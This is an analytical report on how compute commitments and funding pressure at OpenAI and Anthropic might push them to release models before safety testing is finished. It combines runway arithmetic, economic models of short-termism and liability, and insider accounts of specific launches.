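OpenAI has disclosed much less. In October 2025 it promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. In return, GeekWire reported, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and let OpenAI develop products with other companies. In February 2026 Amazon announced that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract. OpenAI has also contracted with Oracle for 6 gigawatts of data centers, most of them still under development in September 2026, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, an article by 鲍 and 张 on a Chinese financial news site. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would owe under these contracts for unused capacity.

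The much larger totals reported for OpenAI ($600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion) are forecasts of its spending through 2030, not sums of signed contracts. OpenAI gave investors the first in February 2026. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported the second in July. The third comes from the July presentation in which OpenAI also projected its cash burn. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compared it with the February figure. OpenAI described the $600 billion as compute and the $856 billion as computing power and infrastructure, so some of the 43% increase may come from a wider definition. That would also explain why the two July figures differ.

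In December Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) called the $750 billion "commitments", which suggests OpenAI has less room to cut its spending than the evidence supports. A company can cut a forecast if its sales disappoint, but it has to pay what it owes under a contract. The Microsoft and Amazon contracts add up to $388 billion, and some of the Amazon payments probably fall after 2030. Without a price for the Oracle capacity, outsiders can't tell how close OpenAI's firm obligations come to its forecasts.

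Stan also noticed that the projected burn of $278 billion was about $27 billion lower than OpenAI's forecast in May, even though the same presentation put computing costs well above the February target. This is possible because partners finance much of the construction. For example, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) reports that in July Nvidia was negotiating to guarantee $250 billion (S$322 billion) of financing for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio that OpenAI would lease. Arrangements like this reduce what OpenAI spends now but add to the rent it will owe later.

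### A worked example

Suppose a company has $20 billion in cash, a fixed computing bill of $5 billion a month and revenue of $3 billion a month. It burns $2 billion a month, so its cash will last 10 months. It has a new model that would add $1 billion a month in revenue. If it releases the model at once, the burn falls to $1 billion a month and the cash lasts 20 months. If it spends four more months on testing, it burns $8 billion before release, and the remaining $12 billion lasts another 12 months, for a total of 16.

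The four-month delay costs the company $4 billion in extra revenue, and it would cost the same with a smaller computing bill. With a bill of $4 billion a month, the company would burn $1 billion a month until the release and break even afterwards. Waiting four months would leave it with $16 billion instead of $20 billion, but it would not be in danger of running out. The table also includes a bill of $6 billion a month.

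| Fixed monthly bill | Released at once | Released four months late | Never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | Cash never runs out | Cash never runs out | 20 months |
| $5 billion | 20 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| $6 billion | 10 months | 8 months | 6.7 months |

More generally, let C be the company's cash, B its monthly bill, R its present monthly revenue, g the monthly revenue the new model would add and d the months of delay. If the company still burns cash after the release, and does not run out before it, its runway in months is

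(C − g × d) ÷ (B − R − g).

The bill appears only in the second bracket, so a four-month delay removes one fifth of the runway whether the bill is $5 billion or $6 billion. But a company with 16 months left has time to raise money, even in a round as slow as OpenAI's. A company with eight months left has to start almost at once, and investors will know that it can't wait long for a better offer.

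The example assumes that serving the new model's customers adds nothing to the bill. That is roughly true under a take-or-pay contract if the company has idle capacity, and in this respect the contract does raise the cost of waiting. Suppose the company paid only for what it used, and serving customers cost 50 cents per dollar of revenue. The four-month delay would then cost it $2 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract, it pays for the chips either way, so it loses the full $4 billion. The difference shrinks if it can use the idle chips for other work during the delay, such as training its next model.

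The example also assumes that existing customers stay during the delay, but many of Anthropic's could leave. Kahn reported that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or quit with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, less than a sixth of the computing and infrastructure payments it expected to make in the year from October. If customers in the example moved to a competitor and revenue fell to $2.5 billion a month until the release, the company would burn $10 billion during the four months and have a runway of 14 months instead of 16. The fixed bill would make this extra loss from competition harder to survive.

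### OpenAI's missed target

OpenAI fell short of a sales target of about this size in the autumn of 2026. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and some 20% below what it had hoped for, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That implies a target of about $62 billion, so revenue was roughly $1 billion a month below target. Over a year the shortfall would come to about $12 billion, slightly more than investors had committed to OpenAI's funding round by early December.

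People at OpenAI blamed the shortfall on the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. That model came out in November, so it can't explain why revenue was flat in October. But the episode weakens the example's assumption that a new model reliably brings in money. A company gains no runway by rushing out a model its customers don't want. A company can also increase revenue without a new model, and OpenAI pointed to its growing advertising business when the Journal asked about the shortfall.

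OpenAI also seems to have had more time than its difficult funding round suggests. It told the Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Radar Digital. If all of that was cash, it would last nearly three years at the 2026 rate of burn. The figure could include other assets, in which case the money would run out sooner. Still, delaying one model by a few months probably did not threaten OpenAI's survival in late 2026. Its contracts matter more for how much money it will have to raise from 2027 onward, and on what terms.

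### The danger of buying too much

Anthropic's bill is also about as large as its revenue. The company expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, or $5.8 billion a month, while its revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, these payments alone would exceed it by about $36 billion over the year. Anthropic could cover that gap with a little over a quarter of the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, before counting the proceeds of its IPO.

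The commitments would be harder to meet in later years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first twelve months. The rest averages about $9.8 billion a month from October 2027. If revenue were then half its level in the third quarter of 2026, the commitments would exceed it by about $7 billion a month. Anthropic could reduce them by using its contract exits, but it acknowledges in its S-1 that it depends on growth: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

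Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

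A company that keeps to this rule should be able to pay its bills after an ordinary delay, because shipping a model a few months late is a much smaller setback than a year of very slow growth. But Amodei was speaking before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic has not published the internal forecasts needed to tell whether these larger commitments still fit the rule.

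### When capacity is scarce

For much of 2026 both companies had too little computing capacity rather than too much, and a shortage can hold a product back. When Anthropic first signed with SpaceX in May, it said the extra computing would let it raise the usage limits on its products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). A shortage of chips had therefore been restricting how much customers could use Claude, though this doesn't show that the shortage postponed a release.

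鲍 and 张 reported that in September an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's figures told The New York Times the company was still very short of computing capacity. They also cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that supply was meeting only about 70% of demand.

A chip shortage reduces what a company gains by releasing early. Suppose the company in the example has enough chips to serve only half of the new model's customers, so the model adds $0.5 billion a month instead of $1 billion. With the $5 billion bill, an immediate release gives 13.3 months of runway and a release four months late gives 12. The delay reduces cash by $2 billion and runway by about six weeks, compared with $4 billion and four months without the shortage.

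Late delivery can also reduce the bill. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned, and Sean points out that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity. If a data center opens six months late, Anthropic loses potential sales but keeps the cash it would have paid. According to the S-1, some suppliers might also deliver less than they promised, or nothing, because they depend on borrowed money.

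Either side can use the 90-day exit, so SpaceX could also take capacity away. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). The clause that lets Anthropic escape a large bill could therefore also leave it without enough chips in spring 2027. If replacement capacity has not arrived by then, Anthropic might have to tighten its usage limits again or hold back a model that is expensive to run.

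A company with enough money can avoid some of these delays by renting computing capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter. A company short of cash might have to wait for cheaper chips, so a lack of money can also slow a release. The delay would not necessarily allow more safety testing, because testing also takes computing capacity.

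## Why might a company short of cash release too soon?

A company short of cash has to persuade investors to provide more within months. Economists studied how that need affects managers long before AI companies faced it, and their models suggest several reasons why such a company might cut its testing short, even if it has no competitors. The reasons concern what investors can see and who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

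### Making results look good before investors decide

Venture capitalists often fund young companies in stages so that they can stop if a company disappoints. Cornelli and Yosha (2003) showed in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* that an entrepreneur who knows the investor may stop funding the company has a reason to do "window dressing", which is making short-term results look better than the project deserves. This assumes that the investor really can refuse to pay and judges the project by recent results, and that the entrepreneur can improve those results without the investor noticing how. If so, window dressing should be worst just before the investor decides whether to continue.

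A company short of cash might release a model before finishing its tests because investors would see the new revenue but not the risks that the missing tests would have revealed. This argument fits OpenAI's next funding round better than the instalments that SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia had promised, because the known conditions on those instalments had nothing to do with OpenAI's products.

An earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), finds that an entrepreneur financed by a simple mix of debt and shares always manipulates the results. A well-designed convertible security removes the incentive, because manipulation makes the investor more likely to convert the loan into shares, which leaves the entrepreneur with less of the profit. This remedy probably had little effect with Amazon's convertible notes, because Anthropic's value rose so much that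 converting made sense regardless of any one quarter's results.

### Cutting what investors can't see

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) studied managers who can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year. Investors see the earnings but not the sacrifice. The managers care about the company's long-run value, but also about today's share price, for instance because the company will soon have to sell new shares.

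Investors in this model know that managers inflate earnings, so they estimate by how much and subtract it. Managers fool nobody, but one who stopped would make the company look worse than it is, because investors would still subtract the usual amount. Something similar could happen with AI models. If investors assume that companies release models as soon as they can, a company that spends three more months on tests looks as if its model isn't good enough.

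An equation shows how far the managers will go:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − π)] × [1 + (π × α) ÷ r]

Here b is the amount of earnings that managers bring forward, and c′(b) is what the company loses next year from bringing forward the last dollar. Shareholders require a return of r, and managers will sell a fraction π of their own shares at today's price. The last term, α, measures how much investors raise their forecast of future earnings when current earnings rise by a dollar.

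Suppose r is 10%. Managers who ignore today's share price (π = 0) will give up at most $1.10 next year for an extra dollar now, the efficient amount. If π is 0.1 and α is 0.5, managers will give up as much as $1.83. If π doubles to 0.2, they will give up as much as $2.75.

Stein also treats π as a measure of how little financial slack a company has. Slack is cash or income that lets the company invest without selling new shares. Even expecting to have to sell shares later is enough to distort a company's decisions now. This describes OpenAI in late 2026 much better than Anthropic after its IPO, because OpenAI might have needed a new funding round every few months.

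The temptation is small for a young company whose future depends on a product it has not yet developed, because its current earnings are a poor guide to its prospects. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." In the equation, α is small for such a company. With π at 0.1, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the sacrifice from $1.83 to $1.34.

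But investors who ignore a start-up's earnings may watch its growth instead. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a manager who can work either on increasing sales or on earning more from each sale. A manager who cares about the share price favors sales growth when investors pay more attention to it, and investors have good reason to watch growth when they know the company is pursuing it. OpenAI's investors cared about its revenue, as their anger over the $20 billion revision showed. A new model can increase sales immediately, so this version of the argument fits AI companies better than the one about earnings.

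Some economists see pressure from investors as useful. Michael Jensen, whose view Stein was disputing, argued that it stops managers from spending shareholders' money on projects they happen to like. Some of what a company cuts under pressure may be waste, and a delay for testing isn't automatically valuable. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022) examines whether investors can also learn something true from behavior that looks short-sighted. Perhaps a company that knows its model is safe can release it early at less risk than others could. But investors could take an early release as a sign of safety only if companies with unsafe models would lose too much by doing the same, and a rare danger may not appear until long after the funding round has closed.

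### Taking risks at other people's expense

Jensen and Meckling (1976) described a different danger, which arises when a company owes money. They asked why nobody lends $100 million to an entrepreneur who has put in only $10,000. Such an owner would favor projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because the owner would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses. They compared the owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake of their own.

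Suppose a company owes $10 billion and can choose between two projects. The safe one will certainly leave it with $12 billion. The risky one will leave it with either $20 billion or $2 billion, with equal chances, for an average of $11 billion.

| Project | Owners expect | Lenders expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $2 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Risky | $5 billion | $6 billion | $11 billion |

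The owners prefer the risky project, even though it is worth $1 billion less in total, because they gain $3 billion while the lenders lose $4 billion. Owners have less to lose from such a gamble the closer their company is to failure. Releasing a model without enough testing could be a gamble of this kind.

Lenders who expect the owners to gamble can protect themselves by paying less for the company's debt or by writing limits on its behavior into the loan. A lower price makes borrowing more expensive, and the owners bear that cost, so they may accept the limits in order to borrow more cheaply. The argument also applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised most of their money by selling shares, because shareholders lose when a gamble fails. But the companies that build data centers for them are somewhat like lenders, since they would lose future payments if their customer failed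 and would not share in its profits if a gamble succeeded.

People an AI accident might harm usually have no contract with the company, so they can't demand a higher price or set conditions in advance. They have to rely on the law to make the company pay afterwards.

### Accidents that cost more than the company has

A company can't pay more than it has, however much a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage as though it caused only $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might spend too little on safety at a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm.

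Suppose a test costs $0.5 billion and reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test is worth doing because it prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But a company with only $30 billion to lose saves just $0.3 billion in expected losses by testing, so it will skip the test if it considers only its own money. It would need at least $50 billion at stake for the test to pay for itself.

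These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. If a court would accept the test as sufficient care, the company with $30 billion can avoid liability by spending $0.5 billion on the test. Skipping it would carry a 2% chance of losing $30 billion, an expected cost of $0.6 billion, so the company tests. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence for this reason. The rule works less well when nobody knows what a court will accept as sufficient care, which is likely with a new technology.

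These models describe individual people, but Shavell (2005) expected many of the conclusions to carry over to firms. In one exception, a party with few assets takes too much care. If an accident bankrupted it, it would lose any money it hadn't spent on safety, so safety becomes slightly cheaper. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, argued that this can happen when precautions make an accident less likely, but never when they only reduce the damage. The effect is tiny for rare accidents. If the company still faces a 1% chance of an accident after its $0.5 billion test, the discount is worth about $5 million.

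### A decision with no competitor

The mechanisms can work together. Suppose a company has a new model, no competitors and not enough cash. It will be worth $100 billion if it raises its next round and nothing otherwise. Its chance of raising the money is 40% if it finishes testing before the release, but sales would increase that to 70% if it releases now. Releasing now also carries a 5% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $1 trillion of harm to other people, a danger that finishing the tests would remove.

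If the company waits, its owners expect 40% of $100 billion, or $40 billion. If it releases now, they expect 95% of 70% of $100 billion, or $66.5 billion, so they prefer to release. But releasing also carries an expected harm to others of 5% of $1,000 billion, or $50 billion. Subtracting that harm leaves $16.5 billion, less than the $40 billion from waiting.

Now suppose funding is nearly secure, with a 95% chance of getting it if the company waits and a 97% chance if it releases. Waiting is then worth $95 billion to the owners and releasing is worth $92.15 billion, so they prefer to wait.

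| Situation and choice | Chance of funding if there is no accident | Owners expect | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding in doubt, wait | 40% | $40 billion | None | $40 billion |
| Funding in doubt, release now | 70% | $66.5 billion | $50 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Funding nearly secure, wait | 95% | $95 billion | None | $95 billion |
| Funding nearly secure, release now | 97% | $92.15 billion | $50 billion | $42.15 billion |

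The owners of the second company are no kinder than the owners of the first. They ignore the $1,000 billion as well, but they have more of their own to lose. Let w be the chance of funding after waiting, f the chance after releasing and a the chance of an accident. The owners prefer to release whenever

a < 1 − w ÷ f.

A company whose funding is in doubt will accept any risk of an accident below about 43%, while one whose funding is nearly secure will accept only about 2%. Someone who also counted the harm to others would release the first company's model only if the risk were below about 2.8%.

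A court order to pay the full $1,000 billion would not change the owners' choice, because the accident would already cost them everything they have. Liability would have more effect on smaller accidents, which the company could survive and pay for.

### What this implies for AI companies

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applied this kind of economics to the companies that build frontier AI. Trout examines whether compulsory insurance would make them more careful, which requires establishing what makes them careless. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and has a commercial interest in the answer, but it did not fund the research.

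Trout asked which companies could pay for an accident that led to a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, and Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might have been able to pay by raising more money, unless the accident frightened investors away. xAI seemed better able to pay than most start-ups because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and a large supercomputer.

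Those valuations date from early 2025. By late 2026, a $20 billion claim would have taken about a twelfth of Anthropic's cash after its IPO and less than a sixth of what OpenAI reported on its balance sheet. But $20 billion is a limit on what insurers will cover, and an accident could do far more damage. Neither company could pay for the $1 trillion accident in the example.

Even on the older figures, Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, a change of mind from earlier work. Trout asked readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident, and doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently. This argument relies on intuition, and it might not hold for a company that could not pay its staff next year.

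A stronger part of the argument is that a company's owners have a reason to avoid whatever seems most likely to bankrupt it, because bankruptcy would take its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout takes this from a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. A company may take more care than is efficient if the main threat is an accident, but it takes less care than its limited assets alone would suggest if the main threat is poor profits. The two companies in the release example differ in this way, since the first is much more likely to fail for lack of money than because of an accident.

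The model fits some AI risks better than others. Evans and Gilpatric were writing about pollution, where safety costs money and brings in no sales. Tests that stop a chatbot from inventing facts also make it a better product, so a company short of cash may have commercial reasons to run them. Tests for a rare catastrophe do much less for sales, and Trout expected companies to neglect those. Evans and Gilpatric also warned that the link between a company's assets and how much care it takes becomes irregular when a major launch will either succeed or fail outright. Some AI start-ups are close to that position.

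Trout thought that at many AI start-ups, the threat to survival managers feel most keenly is falling behind competitors. A company that misses its growth targets may lose its investors and then have to close or sell itself. In this account, the need for money makes rivalry more dangerous, so the paper is not evidence that financial pressure would be strong without competitors.

Compulsory insurance could make companies pay for risks in advance, through their premiums. But Shavell showed that insurance makes policyholders more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are. Otherwise, it may make them less careful. Trout acknowledged that large regular premiums could become a major cost. For a company already short of cash, they could add to the pressure that insurance was meant to offset.

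### Why investors might prefer to wait

In the release example, investors are more willing to fund a company that releases before finishing its tests, even though doing so carries a 5% risk of destroying the company. Patient investors who understood the situation would not do this, because the tests protect the $100 billion they hope to own a part of. If they offered the company a 70% chance of funding whether or not it waited, waiting would be worth $70 billion to the owners and releasing early would be worth $66.5 billion, so the company would finish its tests.

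The pressure to release early depends on what investors know. Stein suggested that well-informed backers, such as a bank in the same industrial group, reduce the need to impress outsiders with current results. A large AI investor with technical staff and access to the company could do the same. An investor that sees only quarterly figures can't tell whether a delay is due to careful testing or a disappointing model. Even a patient investor may be short of cash, as SoftBank was in December 2025.

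Being patient also doesn't give owners a financial reason to consider harm to people outside the company. Suppose funding is certain, but waiting would lose the company enough sales to reduce its value from $100 billion to $90 billion. Releasing now is worth $95 billion to the owners, after allowing for the 5% chance of losing everything. Patient owners would still release now, although the expected harm to others is $50 billion.

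Investors also have to consider accidents that a company survives. A model that leaks customers' data or gives dangerous advice could damage the company's reputation and make the next round harder to fill. Suppose an early release also brings a chance of a scandal that reduces the likelihood of funding from 70% to 10%. The owners would prefer to wait if that chance were above about 44%. If an early release raised the likelihood of funding only from 40% to 50%, they would prefer to wait if the chance of a scandal were above about 19%.

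The threat of a scandal deters a company short of cash from releasing too soon only if the scandal would come before investors pay. If problems usually take a year to appear and the funding round closes in three months, the company gets its money first. A scandal would still hurt later rounds, but a company that might not survive until then has little reason to care. Concern for reputation should therefore discourage frequent, visible failures much more than rare ones.

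Some investors have a further reason for caution because they own shares in several AI companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A serious accident at one company could hurt the others by leading to strict regulation or a loss of public trust. Trout compares this to nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole American industry. The plant owners responded by creating an institute to inspect one another's plants.

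The risk to an investor's other holdings can outweigh the gain from an early release. In the original example, an investor with 10% of the company gains $2.65 billion on average if the company releases now. If an accident would also take $53 billion off the value of the investor's other holdings, the 5% risk of an accident means an average loss of $2.65 billion on them, which cancels the gain. If the investor would lose more than $53 billion on those holdings, it would rather wait.

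Investors with wide portfolios don't always favor caution. They can absorb the loss of one holding, and venture capitalists often accept many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. An interest in the industry's reputation can also encourage secrecy. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout recounts that other plant owners pressed them to settle. Not every investor can influence a release, either. For example, the shares that Microsoft and Nvidia bought alongside Anthropic's IPO carry no votes.

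### Assumptions that may not hold

The example assumes that a company that fails to raise money will collapse. Real AI companies have models, chips, customers and skilled staff, which another company might buy. If the company were still worth $50 billion after a failed round, waiting would be worth $70 billion to the owners and releasing would be worth $80.75 billion. They would still release, but would gain less than half as much from doing so as in the original example. They would prefer to wait only if the company would be worth at least $84 billion after a failed round. OpenAI and Anthropic also had enough money in late 2026 to survive one bad round, so the version with nearly secure funding probably describes them better, especially Anthropic.

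Releasing a model early also probably raises the chance of funding by less than 30 percentage points. Investors may doubt that the new sales will last, and a model that disappoints, as GPT-6.2 did, may bring in few sales.

The most important assumption for safety is that finishing the tests removes the danger. Tests can miss problems, and a company may release a model despite what they show, so a delay can use up cash without making anyone much safer. Suppose that waiting reduces the risk only from 5% to 3%. After subtracting the expected harm to others, waiting is worth $8.8 billion, less than the $16.5 billion from releasing now. Delay is worthwhile in the example only if it brings the risk below about 2.3%.

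Finally, the owners in the example make the decision themselves and count only their own money. Anthropic's directors must also weigh a public purpose, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors. If such directors gave harm to others a little more than half as much weight as the owners' gains, they would choose to wait, even with only a 40% chance of raising the money.

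## What set the date of the releases that insiders have described?

A company can have a motive to release a model early without acting on it. Showing that it did act requires testimony from people who saw managers choose the date, or documents written at the time. Nearly all the public testimony from such people concerns OpenAI. Several insiders have blamed competitors for a hurried release. Only one, speaking anonymously about a single model, appears to have given a funding round as the main reason.

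### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could converse through voice and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024, one day before the start of Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference. In interviews for *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), current and former employees said that OpenAI knew Google would announce new AI features at the conference and scheduled its own event to draw attention away from them. The Wall Street Journal had already published parts of this account.

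One source told Kahn and colleagues that the safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish on time. They pleaded with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier releases at the safety teams' request, against the commercial teams' wishes, but this time she said the date could not change.

In July 2024, The Washington Post had described the same weeks in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people said that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that staff felt pressure to speed through the tests, which took one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

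A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, gave the Post a more favorable account. This person said a week had been long enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. The team had anticipated the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the tests and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start as soon as it received the model.

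The fallback plan shows that OpenAI was willing to change which model it launched. It also held back some multimedia features for more safety work, but it kept the date. The plan had a safety advantage, because testers could report a bad result without forcing the company to cancel its event. But it could not help with a problem that would have taken more than a week to find.

The two articles disagree about whether the team finished its work. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the testing was not entirely complete or verified by the launch, though a preliminary assessment had found the model safe. A safety researcher later concluded that GPT-4o might exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium" and promised not to release any model rated "high".

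OpenAI replied that the later persuasion tests used a flawed method, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. It also denied that Google had influenced the date and said that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with its representative's account, in which the team knew weeks ahead that time would be short and prepared a substitute model.

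Neither article gives fundraising as the reason for the May date. OpenAI closed its next funding round in October, nearly five months later. The evidence that competition with Google determined the date is fairly strong. It comes from several sources, and the competition explains why OpenAI chose the day before Google's conference and would not move the release.

### o1-preview and an open funding round

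On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which was better than its predecessors at reasoning, logic and mathematics. The company was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and the round was still open on October 1. One source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed to release the model almost as soon as it was trained, largely to prove to potential investors in that round that OpenAI still had more capable models than its competitors.

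According to the same source, some employees thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Many of Murati's teams were convinced that it was not ready, but Altman's view prevailed. The post-training team, which adjusts a trained model to make its answers more helpful and safer, was still refining o1 after the release, although OpenAI normally finishes that work beforehand.

OpenAI replied through Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, who both served on its board's safety committee. They described the evaluations as rigorous and said that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely, but they did not address whether the funding round had affected the release date.

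This is the most direct public claim that fundraising hurried a frontier model. It also matches the theory of window dressing, which predicts that a company will try hardest to look good just before investors decide. A few weeks of sales would hardly have changed OpenAI's accounts, while even an unfinished preview could show investors that the company was ahead. But companies also release previews to learn how people use a product, so the choice of a preview doesn't establish whether fundraising hurried the release.

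The claim comes from one anonymous person describing someone else's motive, and the article leaves open whether Altman gave this reason or the source inferred it. A source who had argued for a delay and lost might be inclined to describe the decision unfavorably. The motive is also partly about rivalry, because Altman reportedly wanted to show investors a lead over competitors.

The round closed in October, although Murati and two other senior leaders had announced their departures a week before the article appeared. Investors willing to overlook the departures might also have accepted a later release of o1, but Altman could not have known this in early September.

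### Shorter tests in April 2025

OpenAI told the Post in 2024 that it would allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had instead cut testing time. Eight people, including employees and outside testers, said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). OpenAI released the model in question, o3, a successor to o1, on April 16. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with the six months of testing that GPT-4 received, and adds that people involved described the tests as less thorough and short of resources. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations faster.

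The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. An outside tester who gets a model for a few days sees only part of the company's testing, and automation can save time without making a test worse. But automation doesn't explain why the testers thought the work had become less thorough.

The sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Pressure from investors probably doesn't explain the timing, even though OpenAI released o3 just 16 days after announcing its $40 billion round with SoftBank on March 31. SoftBank had already signed, and the condition on its later payment concerned OpenAI's corporate structure.

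The testers' accounts are much better evidence of how long the tests took than of why managers were in a hurry. Testers can read about a competitor's launch in the news, but few of them would know what managers had told investors in private, so they are more likely to notice pressure from rivals than pressure from investors, even if both are present.

### The code red of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman announced the "code red" in a memo to employees. Fortune (2025) quoted him as writing that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

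OpenAI denied that it had rushed out GPT-5.2 in response. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also reported that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives denied that the model was a response to Gemini 3 at all.

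The executives' account shows that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in the ten days after the memo, but the company may still have brought forward the release of a nearly finished model. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a later date so that they could improve the model. Their request suggests some haste, but it concerned product quality and is not evidence that OpenAI cut its safety tests. Simo said that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

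Two large investments around the time of the launch do not explain its date well. Storyboard18 noted that Disney confirmed a $1 billion investment on launch day, but that deal let OpenAI use Disney's characters in Sora, a separate product that generates video. SoftBank paid its outstanding $22.5 billion on December 26, but the payment did not depend on a new model.

The Wall Street Journal suggested a less direct link with money. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* summarized the newspaper's report that Altman seemed to fear losing customers because OpenAI needed their payments to cover $1.4 trillion of deals it had signed. On this account, Google's progress prompted the memo, and OpenAI's spending plans made that progress more threatening. The memo also postponed OpenAI's advertising plans, a potential source of new revenue. If a lack of cash had been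 the company's most urgent problem that month, it would probably have kept working on advertising.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to concentrate on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). The episode was therefore less exceptional than the phrase "code red" can make it seem.

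### Two launches in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, 14 days after it published its S-1 and 10 days before its shares began trading. On the same day, it released Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions for approved users. The Deccan Chronicle (2026) ran a Reuters story under the headline *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut*, which suggests a connection between the launch and the IPO. No insider appears to have explained publicly why Anthropic chose that date.

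A good launch could have brought the IPO favorable publicity, but it could not have improved the financial results in the filing, which ended with the third quarter. To increase the revenue that investors saw, Anthropic would have needed to release the model by the summer. The company also had plenty of cash and a strong reason to avoid an embarrassing failure in the days before it sold its shares. The IPO may have affected the release date, but it is unclear whether it made the release earlier or later.

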